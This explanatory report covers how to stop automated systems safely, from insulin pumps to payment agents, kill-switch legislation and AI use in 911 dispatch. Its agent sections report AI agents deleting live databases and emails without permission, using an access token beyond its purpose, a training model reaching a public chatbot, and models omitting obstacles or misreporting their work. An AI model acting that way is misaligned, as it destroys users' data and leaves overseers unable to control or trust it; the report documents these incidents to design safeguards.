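An automated insulin pump reads the user's glucose level from a sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can make the user lose consciousness, sometimes during sleep. Stopping the pump is also dangerous, because the user has no long-acting insulin to fall back on and diabetic ketoacidosis can develop within hours.

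When the sensor fails, the pump therefore usually reverts to a background rate that the user and their doctor have set in advance. Tandem's Control-IQ system does so after about 20 minutes without readings. The preset rate is not adjusted for a recent meal or run, but it is close to what the user needs on average. An alarm also prompts the user to check their glucose by hand and act as the fallback controller.

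A sudden return to the preset rate can still deliver too much insulin. Suppose the preset rate is 1 unit an hour and the automated controller has cut it to 0.2 because the user's glucose is falling after exercise. If the sensor then fails, the preset rate would deliver insulin five times as fast as the controller had set a moment earlier. The Omnipod 5 pump avoids this by delivering the lower of the preset rate and its own automatic rate. The user may then get too little insulin for a while, but too little usually does harm more slowly than too much, which leaves them more time to respond.

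Some insulin pumps treat a complete stop as safe only for a limited time. When glucose is low, Medtronic pumps can suspend delivery for up to two hours and then resume the preset rate, even if nobody has answered the alarm. The limit balances the risk that a sleeping user may still be low after two hours against the risk that a faulty sensor could stop delivery indefinitely, which could kill them by morning.

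IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for medical equipment that measures a patient's condition and adjusts treatment automatically. The IEC published it in 2007 and amended it in 2013 and 2020. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration also sets binding conditions for pumps that take commands from a separate controller. The manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when the connection is interrupted, lost or restored. Reconnecting is also a hazard because the controller may have no record of how much insulin the pump delivered while disconnected, and could give the same dose twice.

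## Stopping a software agent during a task

Software agents do most of their work by sending instructions to other systems, which keep going after the agent has halted. A bank may be processing a transfer, a database may contain half of a change, and a second agent may still be working through a list from the first. A robot reaches a safe state by sitting down, but an agent does not reach one just by halting. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem look finished while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. A payment agent that restarts after an interruption can also pay the same invoice twice, much as a reconnected pump controller can repeat a dose of insulin.

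### One interrupted payment

Suppose a county's emergency office uses an agent to pay suppliers during a wildfire. The agent receives a $48,000 invoice for camp beds at an evacuation centre. It checks the invoice against the order, records in the county's ledger that a payment is in progress, sends the instruction to the bank, and marks the invoice as paid. At some point an employee notices something odd and halts the agent. What staff have to do next depends on how far it had got:

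| Last step before the halt | At the bank | In the ledger | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the invoice | Nothing | Unpaid | Nothing, unless the invoice is wrong |
| Recorded the payment | Nothing | In progress | Confirm that the bank received no instruction, then clear the entry |
| Sent the instruction | Pending or completed | In progress | Cancel the payment if it is wrong and still pending, then correct the ledger |
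| Marked the invoice as paid | Pending or completed | Paid | Check that the payment was right |

The ledger shows "in progress" whether or not the agent has sent the payment instruction to the bank. If staff assume it hasn't and restart the agent, the supplier may be paid twice, for a total of $96,000. To prevent this, the agent can write a unique reference number in the ledger before it contacts the bank. Staff can then ask the bank about that number, and a bank that checks for duplicates will reject a second instruction with the same number.

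### What makes a stop safe

Limited permissions reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. The county could let its agent pay existing suppliers up to $50,000 at a time, but not add suppliers or change their bank details. Staff would then have to set up new suppliers by hand, which is inconvenient during a fire, so the county should add likely emergency suppliers beforehand.

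With a confirmation step, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. If the county required one for every action, staff would soon approve without looking, so the county should require one only for actions that nobody can undo. OpenAI gives developers similar advice for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Its sample prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. Developers can also let the model ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so the county's agent could match other invoices while the $48,000 payment waits. Because a model may not follow its prompt, the county's payment software should itself block the payment until someone approves it, and the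 approval should cover only the supplier, account and amount on the approver's screen.

A delay before an action becomes irreversible gives people time to catch a mistake. Suppose the agent starts paying wrong invoices at a rate of 20 an hour, and monitoring raises an alert after 15 minutes. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's rule for its own most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the county followed that rule and took the full 30 minutes, the agent would have sent 15 wrong payments before it was paused. If the county's software held every payment for an hour before sending it, staff could cancel all 15.

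People can take much longer to respond. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In the roughly two and three-quarter hours from start to finish, the county's agent would have started 55 wrong payments, and a one-hour hold would catch only the last 20. A longer hold would catch more, but the supplier may not release the beds until the money arrives. During a fire, the county might do better with a short hold and a second person checking large payments.

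A checkpoint is a saved record of the task from which the agent can safely resume. Here, the agent should save one just before it instructs the bank, and include the reference number. Rollback restores a system to an earlier checkpoint. It suits a half-finished database change, but the county can't roll back the bank's systems. If the county rolled back its own ledger after the money had left, it would erase its record of the payment and make a duplicate payment more likely.

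When rollback is impossible, staff can take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. If the county has already paid the $48,000, it can ask the supplier for a refund or credit against the next invoice. The supplier may refuse or take weeks. Some mistakes, such as emailing residents' medical details to a stranger, have no real compensating action.

Staff can also revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. A bank, for example, will then reject new instructions from the agent even if a copy of it is still running. This works best if each agent has its own key, because revoking a shared key would also stop other agents that use it, such as one paying for drinking water. The halted agent can no longer cancel its pending payments, so an employee needs separate access to the bank to cancel them.

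Before anyone restarts the agent, staff need a report of what it completed, what it never started, and which payments may or may not have gone through. Gulf News recommends deciding in advance who may stop an agent and who may approve a restart. These may be different people, since the technician who knows how to disconnect the agent may not know which suppliers are waiting to be paid.

### Two agents that deleted data

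In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds, so a stop button would not have helped.

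The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. It does suggest that the model had received the rules and that they were not enough to stop it.

Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately, without confirmation. The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

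Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. A token restricted to the test environment would have protected the live data, though Abdelwahab describes no token that covers only web domains. On either account, PocketOS's setup lacked limited permissions, confirmation and a quick rollback. Railway now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours as well, and has added a delay for backups.

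Alexey Grigorev, who runs free courses in data engineering, had to approve the command that deleted his database. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev describes a longer chain of events in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems based on a file listing what it manages. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated everything as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev told his agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to delete only the new copies and to show him the list first.

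During the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive from the old computer and put the original file, which listed the live database, into its working folder. It then suggested deleting everything with a single command. Grigorev agreed, not realising that the file had changed. A confirmation that named the live database would probably have stopped him. An approval should also lapse when what it covers changes.

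Grigorev's nightly backups disappeared with the database. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy, but took 24 hours to make it available. He has since switched on deletion protection and exports a separate backup every night. He blames his own process more than the agent, and thinks keeping agents away from live data altogether is safer than trying to block particular commands. He still accepts some of the risk, because he works alone and full separation would take more time and money.

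### Whether agents report obstacles

After a halt, staff may depend on the agent's own account of its work, which may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports two tests in which the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as the older model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the same finding from OpenAI's system card, that the models are "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

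Unlike a hidden refusal, such an omission can be unintentional. If the county's agent can't open the order for the camp beds, it might pay based on the invoice alone and report "invoice paid". That would be true, but nobody would know that the agent hadn't checked the invoice against the order.

OpenAI had already shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. In tests, it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and didn't accurately report what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets hard. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. Deployers face a similar choice when they write prompts, because an instruction like "finish the job whatever happens" discourages the agent from stopping to ask.

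Adding instructions takes little effort and evidently helps, so deployers should do it. But the county shouldn't rely on the agent's report for anything it can find out elsewhere. The county's software can build most of the report from the bank's records and the ledger, and mark a check as "not done" unless a log entry proves it was done.

### The UK's advice on emergency controls

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

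Its central emergency control is the ability to "pull the plug" on an agent at any time. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, explains that this may take more than stopping the agent's own process. Organisations should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut the link between the agent and the model behind it. For the county, restricting network access would prevent further instructions from reaching the bank, and cutting the link would prevent the model from choosing further steps, but neither would recall a payment.

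The person who needs to stop the agent also has to be able to reach the control. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her inbox without doing so. According to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026), the agent had lost the instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation to save space. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

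The NCSC's advice covers both problems. It warns that agents may lose important constraints in this way during long tasks, so organisations may need to repeat critical instructions, and that they should never rely on prompts alone. Its other recommendations match many of the parts that the county needs:

- Instructions should state when the agent must stop and seek human approval.
- Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as is practical.
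- Networks should block connections by default and allow only the necessary ones, which for the county might be the bank and the ledger.
- Named people should be responsible for the agent, with real-time monitoring for riskier work.
- Logs should be protected, if possible so that nobody can alter them.

The NCSC also suggests starting with experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. An emergency office has to work outside office hours during a wildfire, so it should run these experiments before the fire season.

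Turner quotes the NCSC as saying that organisations should be able to halt agents "immediately", but this is hard to test without a time limit. The county could write: "When an authorised person triggers a stop, the system shall block all new payments within 10 seconds and list every payment with an unknown outcome within 15 minutes." Few organisations seem ready for such a test. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey by the software vendor Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

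### Proposals for a legal kill switch

A deployer that shuts down an agent stops only its own, whereas a legal kill switch would require a developer to cut off a model for many or all of its customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in late July 2026 with bipartisan support, aims to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems that are at risk of causing catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and eight days later Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill with the same name. None of these bills had become law by early October.

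The British government has rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposal to add an AI kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports the government's reasons: Britain can't simply turn AI off, and blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes an MP's amendment to the same bill, which would have let the government shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to endanger life or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. The government's point about misuse elsewhere is weaker against the MP's amendment, because shutting down a compromised system in a British data centre could prevent harm whatever happened abroad.

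In 2026, the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no way to separate these users from Americans, so it cut off everyone, and British businesses lost the models without warning. In an example from Mondaq, an accountancy practice that uses an agent to take on new clients might cope without it for a few days, but weeks or months could be disastrous. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and exclude liability for the customer's losses.

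A shutdown would also halt many agents mid-task. Like the county, each customer would then not know whether its payments had gone out. All of them would face this problem on the same day, when the banks' phone lines would be busy.

Supporters can reply that governments will order shutdowns anyway, as the export-control order shows, and that a dedicated law could at least set clear conditions. Some US technology companies want such a law for this reason, according to Mondaq. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of developers' assurances.

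In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that organisations should be able to revoke one agent's access without affecting anything else, instead of relying on an emergency shutdown power. The executive cites incidents in which Anthropic's models reached live systems during tests because of a configuration mistake, which no such power would have prevented. Revoking one agent's access is the better approach for ordinary deployments, where the fault usually lies in one organisation's setup. It helps less if a model has the same dangerous fault for every customer, because thousands of organisations would each have to notice the fault and act.

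A law could reduce the harm by using the milder options in the AI Kill Switch Act first. For example, a developer could refuse new tasks immediately but give running agents ten minutes to reach a checkpoint, unless those agents were causing the damage. Deployers would still need a fallback, such as another provider or a manual process. The county should keep its list of unfinished payments somewhere that doesn't depend on the model, because an agent can't write a report after losing its model.

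## AI in emergency dispatch, disaster response and planning

A county emergency office may use an AI agent to pay suppliers and use AI to draft evacuation plans, train call-takers, write flood warnings and answer the phone. These jobs differ mainly in how much time people have to notice that the AI has stopped or made a mistake.

| Stage | Time available | What AI does | Example | If the AI declines or stops |
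|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Months | Drafts plans, ranks vulnerable areas, simulates evacuations | Vulnerability rankings for Burkina Faso | A planner looks up the answer |
| Preparedness and training | Weeks | Plays callers and marks trainees' work | Nashville's 911 training system | A colleague plays the caller |
| Warning | Hours | Forecasts hazards and tailors advice | Climate RADAR, which one city has piloted | The agency sends a standard warning |
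| Dispatch and response | Seconds to minutes | Answers routine calls, transcribes, translates, suggests priorities | Norfolk, San Diego County and two Swedish regions | A caller waits for a person |

### Calls to the non-emergency line

Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. In many centres the same staff answer emergency and non-emergency lines, so a question about a towed car can occupy someone who would otherwise take a 911 call. In 2022, Arlington County in Virginia handled 264,414 administrative calls and 78,552 emergency calls.

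Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, explains how Arlington's system works (PSAPs are 911 call centres):

1. The system answers the non-emergency line, tells anyone with an emergency to hang up and dial 911, and asks the others why they are calling.
2. It compares the reply with phrases that the county collected from callers over about 30 days.
3. If it finds a match, such as storm damage, it asks the caller to confirm.
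4. A caller who says yes can get a text message with a link to the right web page. A caller who says no goes to a call-taker.

The county first used it after a derecho, a long line of violent windstorms, when residents flooded the centre with calls about fallen trees and power cuts.

Other centres have published early results. San Diego County's are in Figueroa's *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (2026) and Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. Norfolk's are in WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, and Lake County's are in CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

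| Centre | Calls the AI takes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arlington County, Virginia | About 285 a day redirected | 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022 |
| San Diego County, California | Up to 20% of non-emergency calls | Average hold of 128 seconds on one day in March 2026, against 211 a year earlier |
| Norfolk, Virginia | Over 40% of non-emergency calls | No data yet on emergency response times |
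| Lake County, Indiana | More than 35,000 in six months | None measured |

The AI may not account for the whole drop in calls in Arlington. Staff there entered 19,318 towing reports in 2022, and the county has since hired a contractor to handle notices of tows from private property. Over six months, that change alone could account for up to about 9,700 fewer calls. San Diego's comparison of hold times uses only two days, although the sheriff's office later reported that waits had halved.

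These figures measure calls diverted and time saved, but not emergencies missed. Suppose a non-emergency line gets 1,500 calls a day, 1% of them are really emergencies, and the AI fails to recognise 2% of those. It would miss about 110 emergencies a year, and the centre's hold times would still look excellent. A centre can estimate how many emergencies the AI misses by having staff listen to a random sample of the calls it closed by itself. Lake County has a staff member who checks the AI's work.

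San Diego launched its system carefully. Staff spent six months testing it on recorded calls and trying to confuse it. They then let it answer live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, and ran it through the 12 busiest hours of the day before leaving it on around the clock. They prepared their colleagues less well, and some dispatchers worried they would need the AI's permission to send a deputy.

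### When a caller must reach a person

San Diego's system transfers callers who seem to have an emergency, who ask for a person, or whose request it can't interpret. Salt Lake County's system, which was due to start on 4 December 2026, is "set very sensitive" to any sign of an emergency, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. A sensitive setting sends dispatchers some calls about barking dogs, but this does much less harm than leaving a burglary call with the AI system.

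Centres should add three more triggers:

- The caller is silent or unintelligible, or speaks a language that the system doesn't support.
- The same number rings again within a few minutes.
- The answer depends on something that may have changed since staff last updated the system's information.

The last trigger matters most in a disaster. Norfolk's system also answers questions about whether to evacuate before a storm and where the shelters are, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). It draws only on documents that the city has approved, and staff have corrected some of them within minutes. This makes invented answers less likely, but an approved document can still go out of date as conditions change. During a storm, each answer about evacuation should state when the order it relies on was issued, and the system should transfer the caller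 if nobody has confirmed that order recently.

New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls, but only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). The system asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any reply except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. The system tells callers who say yes that responders know about the crash, and asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information.

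This is a good design because it sends callers to a person by default. Someone having a heart attack near the crash returns to the queue without having to persuade the system of anything, and so does a caller who can't speak. The remaining risk is that a witness says yes and hangs up without mentioning that a passenger is trapped. Because every operator is busy when the system answers, callers who return to the queue should keep their original place.

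### Transcripts, translation and priorities

A person always answers Norfolk's 911 calls, while AI transcribes them and alerts other staff to words such as "gunshot" or "not breathing". A transcript helps when a caller is whispering, but it can be badly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies, including one in which the best speech model got 42% of words wrong. In another, on simulated French calls, training on similar calls reduced the error rate to 16%. If the software drops the "not" from "not breathing", no alert appears, so supervisors shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a call isn't serious.

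Handing a call from an AI system to a person is harder when the caller speaks another language. Norfolk's non-emergency system works only in English because the city didn't want residents to have a long conversation in another language and then reach an employee who couldn't continue it. An AI interpreter on the market since June 2026 lets the call-taker switch to a human interpreter with one touch, and its maker keeps human interpreters as the default for high-stakes calls (Convey911's *ConveyConnect Launches AI Interpreter Built for 911 and Emergency Communications* (2026)).

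Suggesting priorities is the hardest of these tasks. Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials. The Danish trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that alerted dispatchers to signs of cardiac arrest during calls. The model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers in normal practice, but it raised more than four false alarms for every true one. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cases with the alert and 90.5% without it, which was not a significant difference. The trial randomised only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised most of the cardiac arrests in those calls unaided, so the alert could add little.

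The Swedish trial was more encouraging. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. When the dispatcher asked for a comparison, the computer randomly showed or withheld which patient had the highest risk score. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judging by vital signs that crews measured later, 68.3% of the time with this information and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The gain is only just statistically significant, and the researchers warn that it could lose significance with a different random seed for filling in missing data. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

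Dispatchers could override the score, and they followed it 80.9% of the time. Had they always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient in 72.2% of cases, so overrides made the choice worse on average. This doesn't justify removing the option to override, because the trial left out cases where something beyond the patient's condition affected the decision, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold, and a dispatcher's override is most valuable in those cases.

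The interface also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. Dispatchers followed high- and low-confidence suggestions almost equally often, although the high-confidence ones were right 78.5% of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4%. Leaving the low-confidence cases to dispatchers and following the model in the rest would have produced 71.8% correct choices. This is no better than following the model in every case, because dispatchers did no better than the model on the low-confidence cases.

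Lee and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support widespread use. None of the 11 studies that developed new models tested them on independent data from elsewhere or checked their calibration. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision, with set procedures for low confidence, incomplete audio, interruptions and disagreement with the model.

### What Europe's evidence review found

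The broadest assessment is SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), which a group of European science academies prepared for the European Commission in under six months. It sets out criteria for choosing tools but does not rate individual products.

Researchers have found that AI does best at well-defined tasks with plenty of data, in disasters that happen often, such as floods, wildfires and droughts. AI weather models have beaten the best conventional models at global forecasts, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Image analysis can map damaged buildings far faster than people can. But the data may not contain what responders need to know. For example, a satellite image shows how far a flood has spread, but not how many people it has trapped without drinking water.

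When a crisis differs from those in the training data, models tend to perform worse and may become overconfident. This supports Varshney's advice to send rare cases to a person whatever the confidence score. In a flood, the system could do this when the river rises above any level in its training data.

SAPEA advises against relying on AI in four areas:

- decisions that involve moral trade-offs, because AI can't take part in the democratic argument that should settle them;
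- situations that depend on local knowledge that nobody has recorded as data;
- new kinds of crisis, for which no training data exist;
- building trust and relationships, for example between countries that have to share aircraft.

The limit on moral trade-offs is hard to apply because the weights in a risk score can contain such trade-offs. The Swedish system seems to respect the limit, since it only ranks patients by risk and leaves the decision to a dispatcher. But its score combines four predictions: abnormal findings when the crew arrives, an urgent journey to hospital, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. Its designers weighted these 4:2:1:1 to mimic a standard medical score, and different weights could send the ambulance to a different patient. The medical director of a dispatch centre should therefore approve the weights before anyone uses the score, because a dispatcher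 with two patients waiting can't reconsider them.

SAPEA also found no evidence on how much human control is adequate for different crisis tasks. Systems that rank emergency calls are already classed as high-risk under EU law, so centres will have to design human oversight with little research to guide them.

### Warnings with built-in escalation

People often receive a disaster warning and do nothing. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes Climate RADAR, a system that aims to turn warnings about floods and heatwaves into specific advice. It works in four steps:

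1. It calculates a risk score for each area, R = αH + βE + γV + δS. H measures the hazard, E the people and property exposed, V their vulnerability, and S social and behavioural signals. The weights draw on records of past disasters.
2. A language model turns the score into advice for residents, volunteers or city staff.
3. Filters check the advice against local rules and the risk score, and label it with its sources and uncertainty.
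4. If confidence is too low or the advice breaks a rule, the system sends it to a city operator along with the evidence.

The system also has "safety budgets", which limit the damage a wrong message can do. The first alert goes to at most 20% of the people at risk during the first two minutes. If the estimated risk then falls below a set level, the system has three minutes to correct or withdraw the message. Only a person can approve citywide sirens or the opening of shelters.

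If 10,000 people are at risk, the 20% limit means that a false alert reaches only 2,000 of them at first, but a correct alert leaves the other 8,000 waiting. A two-minute wait hardly matters in a heatwave but might in a flash flood, so the limit should depend on the hazard.

| Status | Part of the system |
|---|---|
| Measured | The share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the typical response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes |
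| Tests named, but no pass rates given | Unsafe prompts, mixed languages, delayed connections, missing or late data, and changes of model version |
| Proposed | A "self-healing" engine that acts without approval when uncertainty and potential harm are low and enough of the safety budget remains |

The measured gains are large, but they come from 52 study participants and a pilot in one city, and Lim combines the two. The study also compared tailored advice with generic alerts such as "Flood risk in your area". A clear message written by a person, with a named shelter and a route, might have achieved much of the improvement. The fault tests cover the right subjects, but without pass rates a city can't tell how often the system would fail safely.

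The proposed engine would pass a decision to an operator whenever the potential harm was high, so the worst disasters would produce the most requests for approval. The engine would need a default for when no operator replies in time, such as a standard warning that the responsible official has approved in advance.

### Training with simulated callers

Training is a safer place to use AI because nobody is waiting for help. In Nashville, trainee call-takers practise with an AI that simulates callers, who may be panicking, confused or struggling with English. *Real-World Design and Deployment...* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports that 190 people completed 1,120 sessions over six months. The system has no access to live calls, so if it breaks down, the trainee loses only a practice session.

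Bad marking could still teach a trainee a dangerous habit. Language models were unreliable at checking a whole call against the centre's rules. One model's success rate fell from 78% to 42% as the material grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (pieces of words). The developers therefore translated 1,651 protocol requirements into formal logic. The language model now answers only narrow questions, such as whether the trainee asked for an address, and conventional software checks whether this happened within the first three turns. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the best language model used alone.

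When trainees reported errors in the system, staff checked the recordings and found that 28% of the reports came from the trainees' own mistakes, so most of the reports were worth investigating.

### Planning errors that surface in the disaster

Planners have the most time to catch an error, but one they miss may go unnoticed until the plan is used. Suppose an AI system drafts an evacuation plan for a canyon using an outdated fire code and a map made before the county banned heavy vehicles from a bridge. The draft reads well, and the planner approves it. Two years later, buses full of residents reach the bridge and have to turn around.

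If the system had declined to name a route for the buses, the planner would have phoned the roads department. Chow's rule shows how strongly the option of looking up a fact favours leaving a blank. Let R be the loss from having to look up a fact, C the expected loss from a wrong fact in the finished plan (allowing for the chance that no fire occurs), e the probability that the AI is wrong, and d the share of errors that reviewers catch. The system should supply the fact only if e(1 − d)C < R, that is, if e < R/((1 − d)C).

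If R is 15 minutes, C is equivalent to 500 hours and d is 75% (all invented values), the threshold is 0.25/(0.25 × 500), or 0.2%. At an error rate of 2%, a plan with 300 such facts would contain six errors, and one or two would remain after the review.

A language model's confidence score is far too rough to distinguish a 0.1% chance of error from a 1% chance, so the decision to fill in a fact has to depend on something a person can check. This requirement leads to three duties.

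First, the plan should give a source, an issuing body and a date for every route, capacity and legal requirement. Language models sometimes invent plausible details, so software should confirm that each cited document exists and contains the fact, and check for a newer edition. A reviewer should also open the source cited for the bridge.

The system also has to flag gaps, because readers can easily miss them in fluent text. If it has no current weight limit for the bridge, the draft should contain a visible blank and the name of the office that can fill it. The system should also flag disagreement between methods. SAPEA cites a study that ranked the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, once with an established index and once with a method that derived its weights from the data. Many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by one method were among the least vulnerable by the other,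 although both used the same datasets. A planner who saw only one ranking could send supplies to the wrong places without any sign of a problem.

Finally, someone with the relevant knowledge has to approve each part of the plan. The planner can approve the overall timetable, but the roads department should approve what the plan says about the bridge. As with approvals for an agent's actions, an approval should lapse when the information behind it changes, so a new weight limit on the bridge would mean that the evacuation route needs approval again. The county can also plant a few known errors in a draft and count how many of them reviewers catch, which gives it a measured value for d. It must then remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

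### Working without the AI

Disasters cut power and networks, so an emergency office may lose its AI when the need is greatest. Arlington and Norfolk rely on Amazon's services to answer their non-emergency lines, and losing the connection to those services could disable the assistant while calls still came through.

If the AI fails, the extra work for staff grows faster than the AI's share of calls. When the AI handles a share s of the calls, losing it multiplies the number staff must answer by 1/(1 − s). At San Diego's 20%, staff would get 25% more non-emergency calls, and at Norfolk's 40%, 67% more. If the AI were handling 80% of calls during a storm, staff would get five times as many. San Francisco's blackout caused a similar surge by multiplying robotaxis' requests for help.

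Each stage needs a manual procedure that staff can start without asking the AI for it:

| Stage | Without the AI |
|---|---|
| Planning | Printed maps and a dated paper copy of the plan |
| Training | Experienced staff play the callers |
| Warning | Messages written in advance, sirens, local radio, and a named person who may issue them |
| Dispatch | Calls ring through to people automatically, a recorded message covers storm damage, and call-takers use question cards, a paper log and human interpreters |

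A procedure that nobody has practised may not work. Drills can reverse San Diego's launch by switching the AI off for gradually longer periods. A centre could start with five minutes on a quiet morning, then try an hour, then a busy evening, and measure how long 911 callers wait each time. It should stop the drill if waits become dangerous.

Drills should include partial failures too, because staff will notice a blank screen much sooner than one showing wrong information. In a simulated exercise, a trainer could freeze the road data or remove words from the transcript without telling the participants, and time how long they take to notice.

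### Whether staff lose their skills

Even with good procedures, people may no longer be able to do the work by hand. SAPEA warns that heavy reliance on language models can weaken critical thinking and situational awareness, and that people who routinely delegate hard choices may get worse at making them.

Managers can reply that the AI is taking over work that teaches dispatchers very little. Norfolk's call-takers handle 85 to more than 100 calls in a shift, and their manager hopes that taking fewer complaints about rubbish collection will leave them more alert for emergencies such as cardiac arrests. This is plausible for experienced staff, but new recruits may be worse off, because they learn to calm a caller, find an address and use the computer system on routine calls before they handle life-threatening ones. Simulated calls could replace some of that practice.

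The Swedish trial offers a little evidence on whether dispatchers who use a risk score get worse at setting priorities without it. Their accuracy without the score didn't change over nearly four years. However, the trial withheld the score at random in about half of the cases, so the dispatchers kept practising. The trial also wasn't designed to measure skill loss, and the dispatchers' unaided choices were only slightly better than chance to begin with.

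A centre could use the trial's design as a remedy by hiding the AI's suggestion in a random tenth of low-risk cases, having the dispatcher decide alone, and comparing the results afterwards. Staff would keep practising, and managers would learn whether the AI was still helping. Some patients might get a slightly worse decision, so the centre shouldn't do this with suspected cardiac arrests, where simulation is the better way to practise.

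Practising for outages also takes staff time that many centres lack. In San Diego, 17 of 115 dispatcher posts were vacant in March 2026. But a centre that can't spare people for an hour's drill is unlikely to cope with a real outage, and it should limit the share of calls it gives to the AI until it can spare them.

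## What current laws and standards require

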